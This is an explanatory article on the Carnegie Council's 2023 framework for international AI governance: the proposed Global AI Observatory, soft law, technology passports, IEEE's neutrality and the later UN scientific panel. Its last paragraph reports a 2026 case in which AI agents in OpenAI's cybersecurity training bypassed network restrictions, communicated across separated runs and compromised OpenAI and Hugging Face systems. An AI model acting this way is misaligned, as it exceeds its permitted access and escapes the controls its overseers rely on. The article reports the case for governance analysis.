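# Carnegie Council's 2023 Framework for the International Governance of AI

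## The 2023 debate over a UN role in AI, and who wrote the framework

The Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs, a nonprofit in New York, published a short concept note titled *A Framework for the International Governance of AI* on 5 July 2023. Working with the engineers' association IEEE, the Council proposed five connected parts for governing artificial intelligence internationally. The best known is a Global AI Observatory (GAIO), which would collect, register and report facts about AI systems worldwide. The Council wanted governments to set it up at once.

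### The calls for an "IAEA for AI"

Generative AI, which produces text or images on request, reached a mass public with ChatGPT in late 2022. By the following spring, three cofounders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, were asking for international oversight. They proposed an "IAEA for superintelligence efforts", as Klein and Patrick (2024) recount in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes peaceful nuclear technology and uses inspections to guard against military use, so the comparison suggested a body with inspectors.

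António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, took up the idea in June 2023. VOA reported him as "favorable to the idea" of an AI agency inspired by the IAEA. SBS's *There are growing calls for a global AI watchdog* reported that the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, also supported global safety regulation. But Guterres was more guarded than the headlines. The New Arab's *UN chief Guterres backs idea of global AI watchdog like nuclear agency* reported his caveat that only member states could create such an agency. He could himself set up only a high-level advisory body to review how the world governs AI and make recommendations. The Carnegie Council conflated the two in its note, writing that he had proposed a panel "to consider IAEA-like oversight of AI".

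On 18 July, thirteen days after the framework came out, Global Issues reported in *Guterres calls for AI 'that bridges divides', rather than pushing us apart* (2023) that Guterres welcomed some states' calls for a new UN entity. He offered three models for it: the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization (which sets standards for air travel) and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). These bodies have very different powers. The IPCC, for example, assesses climate science for governments but makes no rules. A government could therefore welcome a UN body for AI that summer without having decided whether it wanted inspections like the IAEA's or reports like the IPCC's.

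To prepare for the advisory body's first meeting, the UN also issued a *Call for Papers on Global AI Governance*. It asked for papers of about 2,000 words on the main issues, current efforts and possible models. Digital Watch's *Invitation for paper submissions on Worldwide AI Governance* gave the deadline as 30 September. The Carnegie Council's team sent its response to the UN's technology envoy, the official in charge of digital policy.

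Klein and Patrick write that by March 2024 the search for a single institution had faded, because the problems were too varied and the geopolitics too difficult. This change affected the Council's note less than the OpenAI proposal, because the note had spread the work over several bodies from the start.

### Soft law, standards and the institutional models

The framework relies on a distinction between hard and soft law. Hard law means binding rules, such as treaties and statutes. In a companion paper, *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions*, Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen define soft law as norms, codes of conduct, principles, standards or guidelines that are not legally binding. Their use of the term is broad enough to include an insurer's conditions for covering an AI product, or a requirement that researchers follow ethical principles before they can publish.

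The Framework for the International Governance of AI argues for soft law mostly on grounds of time. It describes a treaty as preferable but likely to be slow, and argues that soft arrangements can come first and give a later treaty something to build on. It cites as precedent the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which had no binding force when states adopted it in 1948. It concedes that some states dismiss soft law as weak. The precedent does not really answer those states, because it shows that soft law can become binding but gives little evidence of how often or how fast that happens.

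A technical standard is a published specification that makers can follow and others can use to check their work. The international standards body ISO has issued some on machine learning, and IEEE has one on digital services for children. In a conformity assessment, an assessor compares a product or process with the standard and may then certify it. The assessment is only as good as the standard, and Wallach and colleagues admit that the available benchmarks for AI did not yet measure responsible behaviour reliably or completely.

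The model for the observatory was the IPCC. The UN established the IPCC in 1988 to give governments scientific information for climate policy, as Mulgan, Malone and colleagues explain in *The Case for a Global AI Observatory (GAIO), 2023*. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, already had an AI Policy Observatory, which follows national AI policies and trends. The similar names caused confusion, and Wallach and colleagues suggested that the new body could take a different name. They objected to relying on the OECD because it does not represent all countries and its observatory does a different job.

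### The Carnegie Council, AIEI and IEEE SA

The Carnegie Council is separate from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the think tank that published Klein and Patrick's paper. Joel Rosenthal, the Council's president, described the Council at a 2021 event as independent, nonpartisan and educational (transcript in Carnegie Council, *Catalyzing Cooperation*, 2021).

The Council's Artificial Intelligence and Equality Initiative (AIEI), founded and directed by Wendell Wallach and Anja Kaspersen, was responsible for the framework. Wallach is a bioethicist long associated with Yale who co-wrote *Moral Machines*, an early book on teaching ethics to machines. Kaspersen had been a Norwegian diplomat and had directed the UN disarmament office in Geneva. At the 2021 event, Wallach said they began the initiative because AI and the digital economy were deepening inequality while talk of "AI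 for good" drew attention away from it.

The Council's programme page, *Artificial Intelligence & Equality Initiative*, dates AIEI from 2019 to 2024, but *Envisioning Modalities for AI Governance* (2023), the Council's response to the technology envoy, gives its start as 2020. Rosenthal was still calling it a "new project" in March 2021, which fits the later date a little better.

The partner was the IEEE Standards Association (IEEE SA), the standards-writing arm of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. Wallach and colleagues say that standards-making in general involves civil society too little and is influenced too much by industry and governments, but that IEEE's committees consist solely of experts, exclude state parties and use a balloting system that makes capture harder. This may well be true, but it comes from a partner. Konstantinos Karachalios of IEEE sat on AIEI's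 advisory board, the Council now lists Kaspersen herself with IEEE, and the framework gives IEEE a supporting role in the system it proposes.

### Wallach's earlier coordinating bodies

Wallach had been proposing something like the observatory for eight years. In 2015 he and the legal scholar Gary Marchant published *Coordinating Technology Governance* in Issues in Science and Technology. The paper covered emerging technologies in general, mostly in the United States, and opened with the example of gene editing. They complained that agencies, companies, campaigners and standards bodies all issued rules and advice for the same technology without anyone keeping track.

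Marchant and Wallach proposed a Governance Coordination Committee for each technology, an "issue manager" that would act like an orchestra conductor. It would report on existing programmes, find gaps and overlaps, and bring the interested parties together. It would leave regulatory authority with the agencies that already had it, and seek legislation only where soft-law solutions were impossible or insufficient. They thought the committee would also have some leverage, since it could warn an industry that if it didn't govern itself, it would face a more bureaucratic law.

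One precedent they examined was the International Council on Nanotechnology, which brought many parties together to study the risks of nanomaterials. Most of its money came from industry membership fees of $50,000 a year, and some campaign groups were reluctant to join. Carnegie Council faced the same difficulty in its 2023 framework, because it wanted companies' technical help without giving them any final say over norms.

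By 2017 Wallach and Marchant had applied the idea to AI and robotics and given it an international form, a "Global Governance Coordinating Committee". The next version was a 2020 brief for the Saudi presidency of the G20, the forum of large economies. In that brief, *Coordinating Committee for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Jelinek, Kerimi and Wallach proposed a permanent committee of heads of state and government and key non-state representatives. Its organs already included an observatory, along with a policy incubator and an advisory group. They ruled out a single legal structure with direct enforcement authority as "neither feasible nor desirable". Because they suspected that governments might balk at a committee, they offered a voluntary discussion forum as a first step.

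Wallach was also the lead organiser of the International Congress for the Governance of AI (ICGAI), which the Carnegie Council convened with the World Technology Network. The City of Prague's *Prague co-organises ICGAI Congress* announced it for 16 to 18 April 2020, with up to 450 participants. The pandemic stopped it six weeks beforehand, and the organisers held smaller online events in 2021 instead. ICGAI names a Global Governance Network for AI as its main proposal. The idea came out of a Stanford workshop with 20 to 25 experts, some of them from governments, Microsoft and Google. The organisers thought that any new international mechanism would probably lack enforcement authority, at least at first.

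Guterres was planning the AI advisory body he promoted in 2023 well before ChatGPT. At the 2021 event, a UN official described the plan for a multi-stakeholder body, and Wallach remarked that it looked "very similar to what we were putting forward". Wallach left open whether the UN would create the body and whether it would work.

In *Foundations for the Future*, Stix (2021), an outside scholar, classed both the Wallach and Marchant committee and the G20 committee as "coordinators". She saw their appeal as neutral ground where members can avoid duplicating work. But she warned that coordinators have some power, since they decide whom to admit and which efforts to amplify, and that participants with more resources can shift the shared position toward their own. This is a fair worry about the framework too, where a neutral organisation would judge which standards have the widest acceptance.

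Wallach and colleagues list the earlier proposals as forerunners of the observatory. The framework adds a separate part with limited enforcement powers. The G20 brief had rejected direct enforcement authority outright.

### The June workshops and the missing byline

The framework grew out of two expert workshops that AIEI and IEEE SA organised in June 2023. UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, hosted one in Paris, and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency, hosted the other in Geneva. Wallach and colleagues later counted three workshops in June and July, but the Council cites only the two in June as sources for the note.

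The Council lists 24 participants, without affiliations. They included serving UN officials such as Doreen Bogdan-Martin, who heads ITU, Gabriela Ramos of UNESCO and Peggy Hicks of the UN human rights office. Raja Chatila of Sorbonne University was one of the academics, and Karachalios came from the standards field. Gary Marcus and Geoff Mulgan, both familiar from the wider debate, also took part. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, was calling for an international agency too. Mulgan was a professor at University College London.

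Ten of the participants have ties to AIEI. Eight of the 24 are on the Council's list of former AIEI advisers, including Marcus, Chatila and Karachalios, though some of them may have joined its board later. The other two are its co-directors. The Council states that taking part "does not imply endorsement" of the framework or of any specific idea in it, so the presence of ITU's head is evidence only that the agency was willing to host the conversation.

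The Council credits the note to itself, "in collaboration with IEEE", and names no individuals. Wallach and Kaspersen are the most likely drafters. In their 7 July commentary, *Achieving an International Framework for the Governance of AI* (2023), they explain the aims of "our" recommendations and repeat passages of the note in their own voice.

Only one of the observatory paper's six named authors, Mulgan, is on the workshop list. The others include Thomas Malone of MIT, and Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang of the Collective Intelligence Project. Anka Reuel, who wrote the soft-law paper with Wallach and Kaspersen, is not on the list either.

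### From the framework to the UN submission

| Date in 2023 | Document | Who signed it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 July | The framework (Carnegie Council) | No named individuals |
| 6 July | The observatory paper (Mulgan and colleagues) | Mulgan, Malone and four others |
| 7 July | Commentary on the framework (Carnegie Council) | Wallach and Kaspersen |
| 29 September | Submission to the UN technology envoy (Carnegie Council) | Kaspersen and Wallach as organisers |
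| 4 October | "Middleware" article (Carnegie Council) | Kaspersen |

The last two dates are not fully separate, because the September submission already contained Kaspersen's "middleware" text. In it, she borrows a software term for interim arrangements that would connect existing efforts until states agree on a treaty. The submission also reproduced the framework, the observatory paper and the abstract of the soft-law paper. In total, it was much longer than the 2,000 words that the UN had suggested for a single paper.

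Wallach and colleagues report that they had already presented the framework in July, to the UN AI Interagency Leadership Council and at ITU's AI for Good Summit in Geneva. They say policymakers had since discussed it widely, but they don't name any. Guterres launched his advisory body on 26 October, four weeks after the submission (United Nations, *Press Remarks Launching High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, 2023).

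## The five parts of the framework and how they would work together

The Carnegie Council called the framework's five parts "symbiotic" but did not explain how work would pass from one to the next. They are most naturally read as a chain. A neutral technical organisation would identify the standards that most of the world accepts, while an observatory would collect facts about AI systems. Independent assessors would use free technical tools to compare the systems with the standards. A body with limited enforcement powers would then press companies and states to comply.

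### The parts in the order of the July text

The first part is a neutral technical organisation that would sort through laws, best practices and standards to find those with the widest global acceptance, and repeat the exercise as technology and regulation change. It could not give orders, so any influence would come from publishing its findings. The Council did not say who would host it or how to measure acceptance. The second omission is the bigger problem, because counting the states that endorse a standard could give a different result from counting the companies that follow it. Wide acceptance is also a poor guide to quality, since a standard can gain it by requiring very little.

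The organisation could report some disagreements but not settle them. For example, Wallach and colleagues point out that the Beijing AI Principles resemble other countries' principles but use "harmony" in place of "human rights".

ITU has since built a catalogue of standards that covers part of this job. ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* says that ITU and two other international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, proposed a shared catalogue in October 2024, and that ITU then set it up with partners including IEEE. ITU's *AI Standards Exchange Database* now gives access to more than 870 standards and related publications. ITU sorts them by industry and use, so a health ministry can find the standards for medical AI. ITU does not present the database as a ranking, and the ministry would still have to work out which standard other countries rely on.

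The second part, the Global AI Observatory, would publish standardised, near real-time reports on AI systems in use so that others could check those systems against agreed standards. The Council suggested that an existing neutral intermediary could run it, with the power only to report and convene.

The third part is a body with limited powers to promote compliance with global standards, which the framework calls a normative governance capability. The Council suggested that ITU, UNESCO and the UN human rights office could develop it together, with support from technical organisations such as IEEE. It expected UN backing to give the body legitimacy and a mandate. Apart from briefly mentioning a "technology passport", the Council did not list the body's powers, and it did not say whether the body would act against companies, states or both. In the Carnegie Council commentary of 7 July, Wallach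 and Kaspersen conceded that this part might take more time to develop.

The fourth part is a toolbox for conformity assessment and for certifying the processes organisations use to build and run AI. The Council ruled out assessments by companies that develop the AI systems or the assessment tools. It did not say who would do the assessments instead, who would vet the assessors or who would pay them. Existing schemes offered little to build on. Wallach and colleagues observed in 2023 that most certification programmes kept their guidelines private, so outsiders could not check their methods.

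The fifth part is a set of technical tools, which the Council nicknamed "regulation in a box". These are software or hardware for auditing systems, validating them and protecting rights. They would be free to everyone, and the scientific and technical community would adapt them and keep auditing them for errors. Wallach and colleagues would not leave this work to industry because companies build what is profitable, and a tool for detecting AI-generated disinformation may not be. They suggest that an international body could offer financial incentives, or that governments could help build the tools directly. Neither document contains a budget, although free tools under continuous audit would need permanent funding.

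The Council also proposed limits on the role of companies. It regards their help in building tools as essential and wants their advice on technical feasibility and their suggestions about norms, but they would have no final say over the norms, enforcement or who receives the tools. A company could still have a good deal of influence if it drafted a norm and supplied the only working test for it.

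### The treaty argument and the second numbering

The soft-law paper by Wallach and colleagues lists the same five parts as the framework, but in a different order. It puts the observatory last, so its "component (2)" is the normative governance capability, which is part 3 of the July framework. The Carnegie Council submission to the UN technology envoy contains both lists, with the July order in the body and the newer one in a footnote.

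| Part | Number in the July text | Number in the soft-law paper | Suggested host | Treaty needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral technical organisation | 1 | 1 | None named | No |
| Global AI Observatory | 2 | 5 | An existing neutral intermediary | No, but it would help |
| Normative governance capability | 3 | 2 | ITU, UNESCO and the UN human rights office | Yes |
| Conformity assessment and certification | 4 | 3 | None named | No |
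| Technical tools | 5 | 4 | None named | No |

Wallach and colleagues propose that only the normative governance capability requires an international treaty. They state this in one line, but their definitions supply a reason. They define a soft law function as an aim that institutions can pursue without a multilateral treaty. Comparing standards, keeping registries, certifying willing companies and building tools all qualify, because they don't require forcing anyone to act. But an international body ordinarily needs states' consent before it can enforce anything on them. They think the observatory would benefit from a treaty, or at least a resolution, but could start without either.

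Wallach and colleagues also write that soft law can involve "non-legal enforcement", such as pressure from insurers or publishers. If the body's limited powers were of that kind, it might not need a treaty. But three UN agencies could not create legal powers by collaborating. Governments would have to agree to them, and the July text leaves out that step, which is the hardest.

### Passports, declarations and an assembly of states

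Kaspersen added some detail in October, in the Carnegie Council's *"Middleware" and Modalities for the International Governance of AI* (2023). She listed seventeen possible activities, in no order of importance, that existing or new organisations could divide among themselves.

The technology passport is the most developed of the five parts. Kaspersen describes it as an evolving document that stays with an AI system and collects "stamps". Each stamp means expert reviewers have verified that the system meets criteria fixed in advance. Reviewers would add stamps at key moments, such as when the system takes in new data, connects to other systems, is used for a new purpose or is retired. A regulator in a second country could then read the record instead of repeating every test. This design is better than a one-off certificate because AI systems change after sale, but it only saves work if the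 second regulator trusts the reviewers and accepts their criteria.

Kaspersen borrowed the declaration portal from arms control. States and companies would have to disclose what AI they are developing, how they are developing it, and where they deploy it. She calls this a confidence-building measure but also writes of "requiring" disclosure. She does not say who could require it of an unwilling government. National security would be an obvious ground for refusal, and she acknowledges that it will shape how states handle such questions.

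Her assembly would resemble a conference of the parties to a treaty, except that it could start before any treaty existed. States would use it to agree on banning or restricting AI applications that threaten international stability. It would give governments a place to make decisions themselves, which the framework lacked in July.

Kaspersen ultimately wants binding global regulation, with monitoring, reporting, verification and, where necessary, enforcement, "ideally supported by a treaty". She supports hard law more explicitly than the July text, which leaves the end state vague. A government that dislikes binding rules might therefore hesitate to join even the voluntary stage.

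### An invented example: a chest X-ray tool

The following case is invented, but the type of product is real. The World Health Organization (WHO) has recommended software for detecting tuberculosis on chest X-rays since 2021, and EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025) reports that the WHO has approved six such products.

Suppose a company in one country builds such a tool, and another country's health ministry buys it. The ministry has few radiologists and no laboratory for testing AI. The tool gives each image a score, and clinics send everyone whose score is above a chosen threshold for a confirmatory test.

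**Registration.** The observatory would hold a record of the tool's testing, its updates and other states' experience with it. For a ministry that cannot run its own tests, this may be the most useful feature of the framework. But the Council does not say whether the company, its home government or the ministry must file the record, and a company that expected bad results would have little reason to volunteer.

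**Assessment.** The neutral technical organisation would identify the most widely accepted standard for such software, and an independent assessor would test the tool against it. The choice of test population matters a great deal. *Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey* tested twelve commercial products on a sample of 774 people in South Africa. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing, two products scored near 0.9 and others scored below 0.8. Suitable thresholds also differed between products. Even an honest assessment in the company's home country could show the ministry little about how well the tool would work on its own patients. The framework does not specify whether the ministry could insist on a second, local test.

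**Stamps.** The tool would earn one stamp after the first review and another when the ministry connects it to its patient records. It should also need a stamp when the company releases a new version. Kaspersen's examples of moments that call for a stamp don't include software updates, although her list is open-ended. Codlin, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs*, note that makers regularly release new versions that promise improvements, and that nobody had independently compared versions of the WHO-recommended product they studied.

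**Incident.** After the update the scores shift, but clinics keep the old threshold and miss cases, mostly among older patients. The ministry reports this to the observatory, which records it in an incident registry and alerts other countries. Kaspersen wants the organisation that runs such a database to have the technical skill to assess claims, so it could presumably look into this one. Neither she nor the Council gives anyone the power to suspend the tool abroad in the meantime, though the ministry can stop using it at home.

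**Dispute.** The company blames the ministry's old X-ray machines. This is plausible, because *Performance of CAD4TB artificial intelligence technology in TB screening programmes* found that one product's results varied with the X-ray hardware. The ministry blames the update and wants compensation. The dispute seems to fall under the normative governance capability, but the Council does not say whether that capability could hear the complaint, withdraw a stamp or order a remedy. Kaspersen asks whether the International Court of Justice might have a role, or whether a separate body is needed to settle such claims. The Court decides disputes only between states, so the ministry's government could not sue the company there.

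The framework's tools and registries would help the ministry choose a product and notice a failure, but to deal with that failure the ministry would have to rely on ordinary contract law and diplomacy.

### What "limited enforcement" could mean without sanctions

The Carnegie Council anticipated much of this. It called the text a "skeleton framework" and listed how to resolve disagreements and how to remedy harm among its open questions. A concept note this short can reasonably leave these for later. But Kaspersen's article three months later ends with many of the same questions unanswered, and resolving disagreements is a large part of an enforcement body's purpose.

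A body without fines or trade measures could still have some force if others acted on its judgments. Gary Marchant, Wallach's co-author from 2015, gives examples in the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021). Top journals publish stem cell research only from scientists who follow agreed standards. Insurers can refuse to cover a company that ignores guidelines, and courts can hold it liable for any resulting damage. By analogy, health ministries could refuse to buy any X-ray tool without a current passport, and the maker would then lose sales if a stamp were withdrawn.

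Something similar already exists for the product in the example. *Screening and Triage of TB using Computer Aided Detection Software*, a draft WHO specification for manufacturers, states that WHO will remove a product from its list of prequalified devices if the product fails to meet the requirements. WHO does not need the power to punish the company as long as buyers consult the list.

The record of soft law in AI is less encouraging. Marchant and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez collected 634 soft-law programmes for AI from 2001 to 2019. As they report in Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*, only about 30% publicly mentioned any mechanism for enforcement or implementation. That figure counts stated mechanisms, such as committees and indicators, whether or not they worked. Marchant concludes that soft law does better when it has credible indirect enforcement and people see it as legitimate.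 He also warns that it is harder to persuade companies to follow guidelines that would reduce their profits.

The passport would probably work best for products like the X-ray tool, whose buyers are public bodies that want outside assurance. It would have much less influence over a company that sells mainly in its home market, or a government building AI for its own military. A treaty would also be hard to get in these cases.

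### Neutrality and the position of IEEE SA

The Council also lists how to establish and maintain neutrality as an open question. The follow-up papers suggest a few safeguards. Kaspersen would renew the rosters of expert reviewers every two years and make members declare their involvement in AI development. She would also consider placing a repository of standards in a university. Wallach and colleagues take no position on whether the new institution should sit inside the UN, but insist that it represent the whole world. Global representation would help with legitimacy but would not guarantee neutrality, since a body in which every state has a voice can still be thoroughly political.

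Wallach and colleagues' best evidence that rules can limit capture is IEEE, which they describe as having expert committees that exclude states. IEEE SA's *Standards Board Bylaws* set out two methods for developing standards, and this description fits the individual method much better than the entity method. Under the individual method, participants act on their own qualifications and experience, though an employer may pay for their time if they disclose it. Under the entity method, the voting members are organisations, including companies and government agencies, and their representatives may act on instruction.

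The bylaws contain serious protections. No person, organisation or interest category may dominate the process, and the default remedy is to merge the dominating parties' votes into a single vote. IEEE SA explains that each organisation has one vote under the entity method, so a giant AI developer has no more votes than a small university. Final approval requires votes in favour from at least 75% of the Standards Board members voting at the meeting. But appeals cover only procedure, so someone who thinks a committee made a bad technical choice has to go back to that committee and the one above it.

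IEEE is using the entity method for an AI standard that the framework could need. The standard would score AI systems on seven principles, such as transparency and technical robustness, and serve as a basis for ratings and certification. IEEE lists it under its governance board for entity projects and reports that the working group approved a first draft in April 2026.

The Council never proposed IEEE SA by name as the neutral technical organisation that would help judge which standards prevail, but IEEE SA would be an obvious candidate. It has a stake in the outcome because it publishes standards that compete with those of other bodies for adoption, and IEEE runs its own certification programme for the ethics of AI products. In a related scheme for lighter assessments, IEEE charges companies $499 a year to list an assessed product and $2,999 to upgrade it to full certification. These are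 small sums, but a finding that IEEE's criteria had the widest acceptance would bring in customers. According to the Carnegie Council's *Anja Kaspersen* profile, Kaspersen is IEEE's director for Global Markets Development in frontier technologies.

IEEE's place of registration also limits its neutrality. In 2019, after the United States imposed export controls on the Chinese company Huawei, IEEE restricted Huawei employees from acting as editors and peer reviewers. It soon lifted the restriction after seeking clarification from the US government. Moura (2019), in *A message from the IEEE President*, explained that IEEE is registered in New York and must obey US law. The restriction affected publishing, not votes on standards, but a Chinese official deciding whether to trust an IEEE-backed judge of global standards would still have reason to take it into account.

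IEEE SA could still have a role, since it knows how standards work in practice and could report who uses its own. The simplest safeguard would be to extend the Council's rule for companies to standards bodies, so that they could advise and supply evidence but not make the final decision on whose standard has won.

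## The Global AI Observatory, its reception and the UN panel that came later

The Global AI Observatory drew more outside attention than the rest of the framework. The Carnegie Council outlined one version in its July note, and Mulgan, Malone and their four co-authors described a second. Both include a global record of AI incidents and an annual report. They differ mainly on whether the observatory should help check AI systems against standards or only supply facts.

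### Two designs for one observatory

The Carnegie Council wanted reports fast enough for governments to coordinate a response before serious harm occurred. The observatory would also keep four registries. One would record adverse incidents. Another would list new and expected applications, so that regulators could look for likely harm before a system went into use. A third would hold the history of each system, as in the X-ray example. The last would record provenance, meaning where data, code and models come from. The Council does not state this registry's purpose, but an obvious use would be tracing a flaw in a popular model to all the products built on it.

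Mulgan and colleagues proposed six activities for the observatory. It would run a standard incident database, keep a registry of the most important AI systems, and pool data on topics such as spending and uses. Working groups would study AI's effects on jobs, education, media and health care. The observatory would also offer governments model laws to adapt, and it would publish an annual report. Their idea of an incident was broad. Their first example was AI that helps someone create a dangerous pathogen, and in a longer essay for the magazine Noema, Mulgan and Siddarth also proposed recording failures like Rotterdam's trouble with an algorithm for welfare payments.

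This version's system registry is narrower than the Council's. Mulgan and colleagues would select systems by the number of people affected, the hours people spend with them and the stakes. This makes the registry easier to maintain, but a specialised product like the X-ray tool might not qualify. Mulgan and colleagues were also flexible about the list of activities. *The world needs a global AI observatory*, a shorter version he wrote with Malone and others for MIT's business school, names only four and leaves out the pooled data and the model laws.

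The two designs differ on compliance. The Council complained that existing observatories do not "provide oversight". Mulgan and colleagues wanted a "sharp focus on facts and analysis more than prescription" and would leave prescription to governments. But they also hoped the observatory would set rules for giving outsiders access to models.

The choice affects what the observatory could learn, because a company has less reason to report a failure candidly if the report might later count against it. But a registry is not much help to buyers if they can't use it to judge a system. Mulgan and colleagues suggested rewarding whistleblowers, as the US government does, to get around corporate secrecy. That could work in some cases, but US securities regulators fund their rewards from the penalties they collect, and the observatory would not collect penalties.

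The Council wanted a new body partly because the OECD has limited membership and its observatory focused on national policies. The Council also thought that existing observatories did not go deep enough. The OECD's membership is still limited, but the objection to its observatory's focus is weaker now that the OECD also runs an incident database.

### Reception in 2023 and 2024

Independent discussion of the framework's other four parts is scarce. Nearly all of the published response concerns the observatory.

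The sharpest criticism came within weeks, in *AI's Pugwash Moment* (2023) by Anne-Marie Slaughter and Fadi Chehadé. Slaughter runs the think tank New America, and Chehadé used to run ICANN, which coordinates internet addresses. They described the IPCC as a network of networks that works very well for accumulating knowledge, and expected the same of the observatory. But they objected that such a hub "cannot take swift action based on the information it gathers". For swift action, they wanted a hierarchical institution with the power to make and carry out decisions, "such as a functioning UN Security Council".

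They are right that near-real-time reporting is only useful if someone responds just as quickly, but that need not be the observatory. A national regulator could pull a product the day after an alert, and the framework had a separate body, however weak, for pressing companies and states to comply. The Security Council is also a discouraging model, because the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, both have vetoes.

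In *International AI Institutions*, Maas and Villalobos reviewed 49 proposals for new international AI bodies and sorted them into seven models. They put the observatory under "scientific consensus-building", alongside other proposals based on the IPCC. This describes the version by Mulgan and colleagues well, but it fits the Council's version less well because that version includes checking systems against standards, which is closer to another of the seven models, the enforcement of standards. Maas and Villalobos mention the framework's neutral technical organisation in the same entry but do not assess it.

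Some of the attention came from inside the UN system. The Carnegie Council notes that Adam Day, who heads the Geneva office of the UN University's policy research centre, referred to the observatory in his 2024 book *The Forever Crisis*. In May 2024 the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *United Nations System White Paper on AI Governance* recommended that the UN "leverage, enhance, and scale observatories on AI". ITU and UNESCO, which had hosted the 2023 workshops, led the group that drafted it. But the white paper called for observatories to spread good practice in using existing UN instruments, a much smaller job than tracking AI systems worldwide. Neither its recommendations nor those of the Secretary-General's advisory body name the Carnegie framework.

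Apollo Research (2024), a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, also urged the advisory body to back a "UN AI Observatory". The observatory would track harms and near misses across countries, advance the science of testing AI and pass findings between national AI safety institutes. Apollo wrote that, to its knowledge, no existing body performed these functions.

### Why an IPCC for AI is hard

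Maas and Villalobos record two objections that apply to both versions of the observatory. Roberts argued that AI governance is too immature for such a body. Almost two decades of multilateral scientific assessments preceded the IPCC, and scientists agree less about some AI risks than about the climate. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, later said that AI scientists don't always agree on what to expect, or even on how to interpret the existing science, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Why science matters in global AI governance* (2026). He thought an assessment could still be useful if it showed where the evidence was strong and where the experts differed.

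The other objection, from Bak-Coleman and colleagues, is that people who study digital technologies often cannot get data, whereas climate researchers have plenty and understand the main mechanisms. Mulgan and colleagues knew this and gave secrecy as a reason to create the observatory. But secrecy would also prevent the observatory from working unless governments made companies disclose more.

Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, raised the further problem that legitimacy and speed conflict. Representatives of 195 governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, which makes it hard for governments to disown the findings later, but each cycle takes five to seven years. Independent scientists could work much faster, but with less buy-in from governments. Pouget and colleagues concluded that no single body could achieve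 both legitimacy and speed. They recommended a slow, broad UN report with governments deeply involved, and a separate annual report on advanced AI by independent scientists.

This is a serious difficulty for the observatory, because Mulgan and colleagues wanted it to have legitimacy comparable to the IPCC's and to work "far faster", and the Council wanted something close to real time. Limiting the fast work to logging incidents would avoid part of the conflict, since 195 governments wouldn't have to approve each entry. The annual report would still face the trade-off between legitimacy and speed.

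### From the advisory body to the scientific panel

Guterres's High-level Advisory Body on AI had 39 members from 33 countries and twelve months to work, according to the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* page. Its September 2024 report, also titled *Governing AI for Humanity*, recommended an international scientific panel, which the United Nations listed first in its summary of the recommendations. The report also proposed a policy dialogue and an exchange for AI standards, but not an observatory.

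Governments included the panel and the dialogue in the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement of the same month. On 26 August 2025, the General Assembly created the dialogue and the panel, formally named the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, through resolution 79/325.

The panel resembles the observatory in some ways, but this is poor evidence that the framework led to it, since the UN could easily have created such a panel anyway. Maas and Villalobos recount that France and Canada had proposed an IPCC-like panel for AI in 2018. *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* (2025), from the US think tank AEI, traces the advisory body to a UN plan of 2020.

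The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 unpaid members who serve in their personal capacity, with no more than two from any one country or employer. The General Assembly confirmed Guterres's list by February 2026, and the panel first met on 3 March. Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa are its first co-chairs. It released its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July, after three months of work according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). AEI had doubted that a representative, consensus-seeking institution could keep up with AI, but the panel was fast enough at least for summarising research.

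The report covers seven areas, from the economy to child safety. Its central warning is that safeguards are not keeping pace with capabilities. It also supports the objection about data. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that companies largely design the safety tests for their own systems, and that government experts mainly see the results developers choose to share.

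Days later, on 6 and 7 July, the panel presented its findings at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. More than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states attended, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026). The United Nations (2026) collected over 1,500 written submissions beforehand. The Dialogue does much of the convening that both designs assigned to the observatory. It will meet again in New York in May 2027, when the panel's next annual report is due.

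### Which of the observatory's tasks the panel performs

| Task | Carnegie Council | Mulgan and colleagues | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual assessment | Yes, with scenarios for the next two to three years | Yes, with similar scenarios | Yes, based on existing research |
| Fast reporting | As close to real time as possible | Quick assessments | Occasional thematic briefs |
| Incident database | Yes | Yes | No |
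| System registry | Yes, with test and update histories | Yes, for the systems with the largest effects | No |
| Provenance registry | Yes | No separate registry | No |
| Policy help | Choices for governments in the annual report | Policy options and model laws | Options, but no recommendations |
| Checking compliance | Reports would support it | No | No |

The panel is much closer to the observatory that Mulgan and colleagues proposed than to the Council's, but it performs only some of the functions they listed. UN News' *Putting humans at the centre* (2026) states that the panel will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy. Resolution 79/325 also restricts it to non-military AI, so the panel regards military misuse of chemical and biological technologies as outside its mandate. Mulgan and colleagues had hoped that shared incident reports would reduce miscommunication in an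 AI arms race, but the panel can contribute little to that under this mandate.

The lack of an incident database matters most. The panel's first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, published in September 2026, covered a single case. Between May and July, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations bypassed network restrictions and communicated across runs that were meant to stay separate. They also compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The panel relied on disclosures by the two companies, an investigation by the independent evaluator METR and wider research.

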